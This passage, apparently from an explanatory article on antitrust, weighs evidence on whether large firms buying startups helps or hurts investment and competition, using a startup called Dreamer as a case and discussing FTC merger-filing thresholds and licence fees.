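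Economists have studied this effect for decades. Benkert and colleagues cite research showing that startups increasingly choose to sell to another company instead of going public. They also cite work suggesting the opposite effect. Investors may stop funding companies that compete with a dominant firm if they expect it to buy or copy every promising startup. Founders may also build what a large firm would like to acquire, even when customers would be better served by a competitor to that firm.

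Dreamer's case supports parts of both arguments. Its investors reportedly made a profit after 16 months, which should make them more willing to fund similar companies. But Muse seems to have launched without anything like Dreamer's public gallery or payments to toolmakers, so users may have lost a different kind of product as well as a small competitor.

The argument about startups is strongest against a ban on these deals. Requiring companies to report the larger ones would be a much smaller burden, usually some paperwork and a 30-day wait before the investors got paid. If the FTC kept its threshold at $133.9 million and counted licence fees toward it, a deal of Dreamer's probable size would still need no filing.
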